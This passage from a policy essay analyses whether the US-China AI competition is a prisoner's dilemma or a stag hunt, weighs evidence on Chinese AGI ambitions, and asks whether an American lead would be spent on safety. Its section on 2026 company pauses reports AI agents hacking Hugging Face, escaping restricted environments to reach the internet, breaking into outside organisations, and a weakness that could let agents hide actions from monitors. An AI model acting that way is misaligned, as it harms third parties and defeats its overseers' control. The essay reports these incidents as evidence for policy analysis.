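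The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If it is smaller, mutual restraint becomes stable, as in a stag hunt. For example, suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a slow country facing a fast one has a 25% chance of winning. By accelerating alone, a country raises its own chance from 50% to 75%. That extra 25% chance of gaining 8 more points is worth 2. If the added danger reduces each country's payoff by 1, both will accelerate. If it reduces each payoff by 3, neither wants to accelerate first.

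Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose their pace repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat can preserve restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if the countries are better off in the meantime when both are cautious than when both accelerate. The second condition is doubtful, since faster progress brings in revenue sooner. The threat also becomes less effective as AGI approaches, because a country that accelerates first may win before the other can punish it. Restraint would therefore probably be easier to establish early.

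*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by someone who teaches philosophy, gives a simpler test. It assumes that nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence, and that anyone who builds it has some probability of losing control and causing doom. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, mutual restraint is stable whenever that probability is above 10%. If doom is only as bad as victory is good, the threshold rises to 50%. The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

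Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, according to the post. People may also disagree about the value of winning. One commenter pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning enormously, because it could save his own life.

The threshold in this model doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, so someone who fears permanent Chinese tyranny can still be in a stag hunt. But they need much more reassurance that China won't race than someone who agrees about the danger of AI but fears losing less. Suppose the chance of doom is 30% and doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. If losing is only as bad as victory is good, the United States should race if it thinks China is more than about 74% likely to race. If losing is as bad as doom, the figure falls to about 36%.

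Whether it is rational to race depends on what governments believe. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and acknowledge that different perceptions would change the game. A president who considers loss of control a fantasy will see a prisoner's dilemma and race. Even if the other president understands that they are in a stag hunt, he should race too if he expects his rival to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also identifies the harm from losing control as the key variable and argues that governments' estimates of it are rising. If this is right, a moratorium could come to serve each country's own interest.

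### What a second racer adds

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Their numbers don't settle this, because they assign 0 to the outcome for a country that holds back alone, no matter how dangerous the race is. But an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans too, so this number should fall as the danger rises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they leave this out of their tables.

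The following illustration counts the payoff from catastrophe separately. Suppose China is certain to race, and a catastrophe is worth −10 to the United States. Without a catastrophe, the United States gets 2 if it also races and 0 if it doesn't. If China racing alone carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, holding back is worth −3. If American participation raises the risk to *q*, racing is worth 2 − 12*q*. Racing is therefore the better choice as long as *q* is below about 42%, which means American participation adds less than roughly 12 percentage points to the risk.

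The worse a catastrophe would be, the less added risk it takes to make joining the race irrational. If catastrophe is assigned a value of −100, joining stops being rational once the total risk exceeds about 31%, at which point even a slight increase in risk outweighs the advantage of joining.

The case for joining a race that has already begun depends heavily on the size of this increase, and plausible arguments give very different answers. Suppose each country's project has an independent 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and both finish. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 51%, and the United States should stay out. But the forum post assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one, so only the winner's project matters, and a second project adds danger only by making the first one hurry. In a reply to a commenter, the author adds that if a loser's AI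 could also cause doom, mutual restraint would be the only stable outcome when the risk is high enough.

American participation could even reduce the danger. If an American project had only a 20% chance of catastrophe and an even chance of beating the Chinese one, the average risk would fall from 30% to 25%, provided that competition made neither side more careless. This view fits Amodei's wish for a careful democracy to be in front, but not Tegmark's expectation that competitors will cut corners.

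The RAND model assumes that the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so it can discourage the first country from accelerating but never the second. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that the players' strategies could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

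### The "suicide region"

The same assumption leads the finance scholar David Tan to an even bleaker conclusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that no catastrophe is too large for rational countries to risk, as long as everyone would suffer it equally and only the winner would get the prize.

Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to the country that deploys it first, costs 10 to deploy, and has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −500 to each country. The leader's expected payoff is 50 − 250 − 10, or −210. The follower gets none of the prize but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −250. Both countries would be better off if nobody deployed, but if one of them is going to, each would rather be the leader, whose expected payoff is 40 higher.

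If the catastrophe is ten times worse, both payoffs fall to about −2,500, but the difference between them is still 40. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The "suicide region" is his term for the range of cases in which countries deploy despite an expected loss. In this example, it includes every prize worth between 20 and 520. With the worse catastrophe, it extends to 5,020, because the prize has to be much larger before deployment no longer carries an expected loss.

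The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument for policymakers in January 2026. The institute observes that in an ordinary market, "if a product has a 50% chance of exploding, you don't build it". States might build superintelligence anyway because they consider certain defeat worse than a shared risk of extinction. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, under which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. A rival's mistakes could still destroy a country that declines to build superintelligence.

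The algebra is correct, but it compares being first with being second when somebody is about to deploy, and doesn't address whether both countries could have held back. Tan accepts this, explaining that RAND's model covers the choice before a race starts, whereas he takes the opponent's acceleration as given. Under that assumption, the same holds in a stag hunt, where a hunter whose partner has left should leave too. Tan's result is a strong reason to prevent a race from starting, but it doesn't show that one is inevitable.

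Tan also assumes that a country can't make the world safer by waiting. This fits oddly with his model's assumption that the chance of a safe deployment rises with the time spent on safety research. If American restraint led China to take two more years, the risk would fall, and the size of the catastrophe would no longer cancel out. It cancels exactly only if China would deploy at the same time and with the same safeguards whatever the United States did.

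If a country thinks it is more careful than its rival, it has more reason to race the worse a catastrophe would be. Suppose the United States believes its own deployment would be safe 60% of the time and China's only 50%. Being first is then worth 100 more than being second if a catastrophe is valued at −500, and 550 more if it is valued at −5,000. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and sees it in the public reasoning of Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman. Both countries may believe they are the safer one, but they can't both be right. If a country expected its own haste to make the world more dangerous, a worse catastrophe would give it less reason to race.

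Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. The attack on Hugging Face gives this prediction some support, though it was a mild test. Several company heads endorsed a slower pace afterwards, but Trump still refused to slow down.

Tan would change the payoffs instead. One proposal is to make developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of a global catastrophe to offset the danger fully, and Tan admits nobody could pay that. A smaller deposit would still discourage recklessness, but somebody would need the authority to collect it from both superpowers.

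His other proposal is for the winner to share the prize. In the example above, being first stops being an advantage once the loser is sure of 40% of the gains. Leopold Aschenbrenner would also offer China a share, but only once America was clearly winning. To discourage a race, America would have to make the promise much earlier, and China would have to believe that America would keep its promise even after gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

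## Whether China is racing to AGI

All these calculations depend on how likely China is to race. By Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, a government that spent heavily on AI for its factories and hospitals wouldn't be racing, because reaching AGI first wouldn't be its main goal.

Four kinds of evidence would suggest that China is racing to AGI. Its leaders would make AGI a goal and talk as if it were near, concentrate money and chips on a few frontier projects instead of spreading them across the economy, hide the work from foreigners, and let developers skip safety checks that slow them down. Being behind the United States is not evidence either way, because a country that is behind may or may not be trying to catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in a clip from Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that China is "trailing substantially", which doesn't show whether it is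 racing.

### What Beijing says it wants

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025, is a staged debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. They argue about whether powerful people in China expect AGI within years rather than decades.

The Believer points out that in spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of "artificial general intelligence". The Skeptic replies that the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. A couple of months later, an article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained the phrase this way. The industry ministry then included "AGI" in a funding round alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects it described were to have data centres with 1,024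 processors by 2025, when American companies were building clusters about a hundred times as large.

The Believer quotes a more recent article by Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. In February 2025 Gao wrote in the People's Daily that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and was a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". This sounds like a race, though Gao was not announcing a policy.

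DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also met Xi and Premier Li Qiang within weeks of his company's breakthrough. The Skeptic says Liang got two mentions from Li in the government's annual report, one of AI-enabled phones and computers and one of "AI Plus", a policy of spreading AI through existing industries and services. AI Plus had already been in the previous year's report. If Liang asked for help to build AGI, he doesn't seem to have received it.

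In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet (Xi 2026, *Full text*, the official English version). He wanted it to modernise traditional industries and create new ones, "so that all sectors and businesses can benefit". He credited AI Plus with helping China's recent progress, and said the core industries of its "smart economy" were worth at least a trillion yuan. He linked China's economic plans to the five-year plan that began in 2026. He did not present AGI or superintelligence as a Chinese goal.

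He also said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that its development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country". China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. Officials at the same conference called AI "a key variable" for economic growth, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

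The speech is good evidence of what Beijing wants other countries to think but weaker evidence of what it plans, because a leader who was racing would have little reason to announce it in front of the UN secretary-general. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group still saw ambition in the speech, telling Reuters that China intended to lead the world in both AI technology and standards, as The Straits Times' *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* reports. But a country could lead in both without building AGI.

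China's domestic policies fit the speech. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as intent on spreading AI through every level of the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, it may express only the journal's own view, and some Chinese readers interpret "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The Skeptic's claim in 2025 that nobody in the leadership's compound was "feeling the AGI" is now harder to make with confidence.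 But officials who expect an intelligence explosion have a reason to get there first as well as a reason to be afraid, and the same expectation persuaded Aschenbrenner that the United States had to win.

### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI. Liang has said of DeepSeek, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, who runs the start-up Moonshot AI, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, spoke of research on superintelligence and of an "aim to lead the world". Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established technology companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence.

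Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a reason for pursuing AGI that is commercial and doesn't depend on rivalry with the United States. He argued that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a technology that could do more than 80% of what people can do would create the world's largest industry.

Other Chinese executives are less interested. Baidu's Robin Li said that today's best AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, the investor Kai-Fu Lee asked, "What is the grand prize of AGI?", according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Xi Touts Open-Source AI and Takes a Swipe at U.S. Dominance*. He was criticising Silicon Valley's belief that the winner would take everything, which is also the premise of a race between states.

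The enthusiasts have grown more specific since ChinaTalk's debate. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* reports that leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing in January 2026. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they may be working on recursive self-improvement without expecting it to lead to an intelligence explosion.

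Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. They can also mistake a company's ambition for the government's. OpenAI was trying to build AGI for years before any official body recommended that Washington do so, and it would have been wrong to infer from the company's mission statement that the US government was racing.

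The distinction between Chinese companies pursuing AGI and the Chinese government pursuing it may not reassure Washington much, because Beijing could take control of AGI if Alibaba built it first. But the distinction matters a great deal to anyone who wants an agreement, because a government that is not itself committed to AGI would give up less by restraining its companies.

### Money and chips

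In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, the largest sum cited in the debate. The heads of Zhipu and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were among the co-chairs of the launch, and officials from the main economic and technology ministries attended. The bank's chairman called large AI models a "strategic pillar" of national security. The Believer considers this clear evidence of China's commitment.

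The Skeptic answers that the money is for the whole AI industry, including robots, drones, biological manufacturing and new materials. State banks also tend to avoid risky bets. The plan consists of loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as investment, so borrowers will have to repay much of the money, and for that they need customers sooner than they need AGI. The Believer's one good reply is that the chairman named computing centres in China's eight official AI hubs as a priority.

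A month later, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. The table compares both plans with the American figures that ChinaTalk used.

| Spender | What the figure covers | Billions of dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cloud and AI hardware, planned over three years | 17.5 |
| Bank of China | Finance for the whole AI industry, planned over five years | 28 |
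| Google | Capital spending in 2024 | 52.6 |
| Microsoft | Capital spending in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Amazon | Capital spending in 2024 | 77.8 |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture | Planned spending | 100 |

ChinaTalk divided each Chinese commitment by the number of years it covers and compared the result with one year of American spending. On this basis, the three American companies together spent almost twelve times as much as Alibaba planned to. Even if all the money in the Bank of China's plan went into computing, the bank and Alibaba together would spend less per year than Google did.

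The comparison is rough. It sets planned Chinese spending against money that the American companies had already spent, some of it on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. It also omits other large Chinese buyers, including ByteDance and Tencent, and doesn't cover either country's spending since early 2025. But these problems would have to be enormous to account for a gap this large. Abiri's comparison of the two countries' AI computing power also points to a wide gap.

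The evidence on chips is harder to interpret. In early 2025 nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies were. The Believer blames export controls. The Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in principle enough for ten such clusters, but they were scattered among small data centres that were often partly idle. A government in a hurry to build AGI would presumably have concentrated them. China was also putting $47 billion into the third round of its national semiconductor fund, but any country cut off from foreign chips would want its own, whether for AGI, cars or missiles.

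ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no national effort to pool resources for it. It said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically and changed their public tone. By late 2026 the tone had changed somewhat, as *Qiushi* shows, but there was still no public sign of a central project. In July 2026 ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discussed full nationalisation of Chinese AI as one of three future scenarios.

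### Secrecy and speed

Chinese companies give away many of their best models. Hours before Xi's speech, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it described as the world's largest open model, and Xi then encouraged open source in the speech. A government that thought a few months' lead would decide the future would be unlikely to let its companies publish their work for Americans to copy. Rendall and colleagues also point out that nobody has yet seen secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race.

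However, open release is weaker evidence that China isn't racing than it looks. A company that is behind reveals little that the leader doesn't already know when it publishes a model, and it gains users. It may also keep a better model to itself. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls the popularity of Chinese open models a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. That would be a good reason to publish models even if China were racing.

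The openness may not last. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times carried the story, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), nine days before Xi praised open source. The limits could cover open models and unreleased ones. Officials also suggested treating theft or leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could invest in start-ups, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. In June they had tightened the rules on deals involving foreign parties and Chinese technology or data. Chinese authorities have also reportedly advised AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

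This is the best recent evidence that Beijing sees frontier AI as a strategic asset. It doesn't show that Beijing wants AGI, because governments guard jet engines and chip designs similarly. It was also unclear whether the limits would take effect. If Chinese companies do stop publishing their best models, they may have ordinary reasons. Schaefer mentions the rising cost of training, which makes companies want to charge for access, and the growing danger of releasing powerful models to everyone.

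Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to let the public use it. A company can keep training its next model while regulators examine the last one, so slow product approval is compatible with a fast race in the laboratory. The delay therefore doesn't prove the Skeptic's claim that Beijing puts control ahead of speed. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says China still regulates mainly applications and imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Xi wants AI to advance "with both speed and stability". This leaves open which he would sacrifice if he had to choose.

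### Why the evidence fits more than one answer

It is hard to tell from how China develops AI whether its government wants AGI, because a government with no interest in AGI would make many of the same choices as one that badly wanted it but couldn't get enough good chips. Either would build smaller clusters than the Americans, favour efficient models and use AI in factories, where it can be useful without 100,000 of the best processors. Either might also describe this as a deliberate strategy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choices to both industry constraints and government policy, which is probably right but doesn't show what the policy would be without the constraints. Chinese executives worry that they can't close the gap with the US without better chips.

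American chip sales could help distinguish between the two explanations. The Trump administration has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If Beijing directed those chips to one or two giant training projects, the chip shortage would look like the main reason it hadn't done so before. If companies used them mostly to serve customers, and officials didn't object, the Skeptic's explanation would seem more plausible. A clean test will be hard to get, because many people oppose the sales for fear that Beijing would use the chips for giant training projects.

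A secret project is harder to rule out, because a successfully hidden one would leave no visible evidence. Finding no evidence still makes such a project less likely, by an amount that depends on how likely Beijing would be to hide it successfully. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is racing, and a 40% chance that it would manage to hide the fact if it were. After looking and finding nothing, this person should lower the 30% to about 15%. If they instead thought Beijing would have a 90% chance of hiding it, they should lower the estimate only to about 28%.

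Anyone who believes China has a hidden AGI project needs to explain how it stays hidden. A small team with a few thousand chips could escape notice, but on most accounts AGI requires far more computing power than that, and Amodei thinks a country would struggle to hide such large purchases of chips. A hidden project is therefore most plausible in its early stages, or if Chinese researchers found a way to build AGI with much less computing power. Beijing could also forgo a separate project and wait to see which of its companies succeeded.

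On the public evidence, the Chinese state is probably not racing to AGI in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, though some Chinese companies may be. But the state is building much of what it would need to start racing, including domestic chips, data centres and several capable laboratories. Aschenbrenner forecast what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes", so evidence that it hasn't mobilised yet doesn't refute him.

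### Whether American racing would start a Chinese race

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to once the idea of a race spreads. Chinese leaders would see Americans spending vast sums, withholding chips and talking about dominance, and conclude that the United States was seeking a decisive strategic advantage. They would then start the crash programme that the Americans had wrongly believed was already under way, and the Americans would take that programme as proof that they had been right.

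American behaviour apparently made Beijing more protective of its AI in the summer of 2026. In June the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos. Two sources told Reuters that Chinese officials feared the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said that China should build its own Mythos. The talks about restricting access to Chinese models took place at about the same time. But Zhou was asking for a cyber tool to match an existing American one, not for a national project to build AGI.

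China also has its own reasons to speed up. Its 2030 goal dates from 2017, years before Washington began to debate a Manhattan Project for AGI. The burst of investment and official attention in early 2025 followed DeepSeek's success, which Chinese investors took as a sign that their own companies could compete. One investor, Allen Zhu, had called AGI's advocates delusional but later said DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI. If AI becomes more impressive, both governments may speed up without either provoking the other.

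Timing alone therefore can't confirm the claim. The strongest confirmation would be internal Chinese documents that cite an American AGI effort as the reason for starting a Chinese one. Failing that, observers could look for a sudden change in how Beijing allocates chips and money soon after an American decision, such as Congress funding an AGI project. Neither a Chinese breakthrough nor a new supply of chips could be a plausible explanation for the change. It would also have to move resources from AI Plus to a few laboratories trying to build AGI, so a rush to build cyber tools wouldn't be enough.

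Lifland's proposal that American companies pause first would test whether fear of American racing drives China to race. If Beijing began to pool its chips even after a pause, that fear would be a poor explanation. If it held back, it might no longer be afraid, or it might never have intended to race.

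## Whether a lead would be spent on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead over China so that American developers can "cash in" part of it on safety work. Several groups have measured the American lead, and in 2026 the leading companies stopped some of their work. These provide some evidence of how much time a lead would provide and whether developers would use it for safety.

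### How long the lead is

One common estimate is that open AI models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers, by four months. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model, found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better, and averaged the delays.

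That is a lenient test, because an open model could pass it and still probably be worse. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the delay grew to six months. The open models were also 8 points behind on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The real gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

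*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, gave a similar figure. It put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

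Neither figure measures the gap between the United States and China. OpenAI and Google have released open models too, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and sells access to them. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is related to the gap between the countries, but a Chinese company could have a better model that it hasn't released.

Epoch AI has also compared the two countries directly, and found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of two months. CAISI's figure is more convincing because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that weren't public, whereas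 DeepSeek chose which results to report.

Then Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and it beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said it had overturned the conventional view that the gap was six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

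The same model did much worse at hacking. It completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026) reported that by mid-September the model had also fallen from third to ninth in a general ranking as American companies released new models.

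Some of the disagreement arises because some people measure the gap in scores and others in months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by 2.7% in March. But a small difference in score can take months to make up.

The newest recent estimate is also the largest. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, suggested that the American lead could reach nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and finding it harder to learn from American models. This estimate is partly a forecast and comes from the trade press. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a firmer result from October, six to seven months, but it covers only hacking.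 On general tests, the lead is probably between seven and nine months, though it may briefly have been much shorter in July.

### What a pause would cost

The table shows how much of a lead the United States would use up if all its companies stopped completely and China continued at full speed.

| Length of pause | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 13% | 7% | 6% |
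| Three months | 75% | 43% | 33% |
| Six months | 150% | 86% | 67% |
| One year | 300% | 171% | 133% |

A two-week pause would use about an eighth of the shortest of these leads, so the United States could pause briefly and stay ahead on all of these estimates. A three-month pause would use most of a four-month lead but less than half of a seven-month one. The United States would stay ahead after the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need only if the higher estimates are right, and its remaining lead would be one to three months. None of these leads is long enough to provide Dario Amodei's extra year or two.

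Uncertainty about the size of the lead discourages long pauses. A three-month pause would leave the United States five months ahead by CAISI's estimate, but a month behind by DeepSeek's figures.

### How a lead could disappear without a pause

A rival can also catch up by distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the leader's answers to a very large number of questions. The rival then doesn't have to find out for itself what works. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society told Sowetan that American labs use enormous computing power to advance the frontier, while Chinese developers can learn from the results. Several leading Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

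Distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at coding than at hacking, as The Decoder suggests. American companies put safeguards on the public versions of their models to stop them from helping hackers, so a rival would find few good examples of hacking to copy.

How much Chinese companies could gain from distillation during a pause depends on which models American companies keep selling. If American companies stopped training but released a powerful model they had already finished, Chinese companies could spend the pause learning from it. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would roughly double if China couldn't learn from American models, which suggests that distillation matters a great deal. Companies can make copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and Tom's Hardware reports that companies increasingly hide the reasoning a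 model writes before it answers.

Stealing model weights would be faster, because the thief gets the finished model. Suppose an American company eight months ahead of China completes a model on 1 January and then pauses for three months to study it. If spies copy the weights on 1 March, Chinese developers can start work on a successor a month before the Americans do. They would still need enough chips to run the model and train the next one. But pausing would give spies more time to steal the most dangerous model while the company's own progress stopped.

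OpenAI's tests in September show how weak the protection can be. Its AI agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The company fixed the weaknesses, some of which a spy might also have been able to use. So although time spent on security can use up part of a lead, it can also help protect it.

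### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI has paused training twice. In August, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in training powerful models. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that smaller training runs continued, partly to test new protections, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. According to its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August after isolating its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and expanding its monitoring.

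The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days. OpenAI used teams of agents to look for other ways out, fixed what they found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

Anthropic stopped a narrower range of work. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks.

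People who want the United States to stay ahead can fairly point out that these companies stopped voluntarily, with rivals close behind. The American lead apparently survived, since estimates of it were no smaller in November than in May. But other American companies kept working, and China was having trouble getting chips, so this doesn't show that the lead would survive a pause by the whole industry.

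Critics of the race can reply that the companies stopped only after their systems had attacked somebody or escaped. They also stopped for problems that engineers know how to fix. OpenAI could look for holes in its network, close them, and have its agents try again. No comparable test would show that a company had solved alignment, so it would have to decide how long to wait without knowing whether the extra time had helped. A company that stops for 11 days to repair its security might not stop for six months to study deception.

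OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after the event. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published a review from earlier in the year that found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

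Permanent precautions may eventually slow AI development more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to Profile.ru. If this applied to all of a company's work, and progress depended only on computing power, the company would get ten months' work done in a year. The two months lost would be more than twice as long as OpenAI's two training pauses combined. If OpenAI keeps up the monitoring after people stop asking about Hugging Face, that would be a better sign than a short pause that it is willing to spend a lead on safety.

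### Whose lead it is

The United States may be eight months ahead of China, but no American company leads its domestic rivals by that much. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's best model was less than three points ahead of Google's and about four points ahead of Meta's. At the recent rate of progress, those gaps amount to a little over two months and less than four months. The differences are smaller than the margins of error, so they may not have been real.

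If OpenAI had paused for three months, Google would probably have overtaken it while the United States stayed well ahead of China. The country would have lost little, but OpenAI could have lost customers, researchers and investors. Each company therefore has a reason to refuse a pause even when it would do the country little harm. That would remain true if the American lead over China grew, or if China stopped developing AI altogether.

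Anthropic has put this concern into its own rules. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

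The change is consistent with Aschenbrenner's argument, since only a company that is ahead can stop without falling behind. But if every company followed the same rule in a close race, none would pause, however dangerous their models were. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a pause by one company would only have let less careful ones take the lead, and that Anthropic did stop some of its work six months later. Anthropic was not required to stop, however, and the old pledge was meant for the occasions when stopping would set a company back the most.

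OpenAI had earlier made a smaller promise, to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note reports that it broke this promise, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Keeping the promise would have required OpenAI only to divide its resources differently, without stopping anything.

### How large a lead would be enough

A government could make every American company slow down at once, which would remove their fear of falling behind one another. But it would first have to decide that the country was far enough ahead of China. Zilan Qian spoke to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down. She asked how big it had to be, and nobody gave her a clear answer. Judging from their policies, she thinks the answer is "the larger, the better". If so, they will never consider the lead large enough to slow down.

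Qian argues that people anxious about China keep changing what they worry about. When American models do better on tests, they worry that China's engineers, electricity or data will soon let it catch up. She thinks most of these fears are exaggerated. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the extra power for frontier AI without enough advanced chips. And of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

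Some of the fears may prove right, since a country can't know in advance which advantage will matter. But someone who treats every Chinese strength as a reason to wait isn't really planning to trade a lead for safety. A country that is racing, in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, tries to avoid anything that would slow its own development, so it has to stop racing before it can spend its lead on safety.

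President Trump says that "we are leading China, and all others" (quoted in Rendall et al.), but he has shown no sign of wanting to use a lead to make AI safer.

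## Whether an agreement with China could be kept

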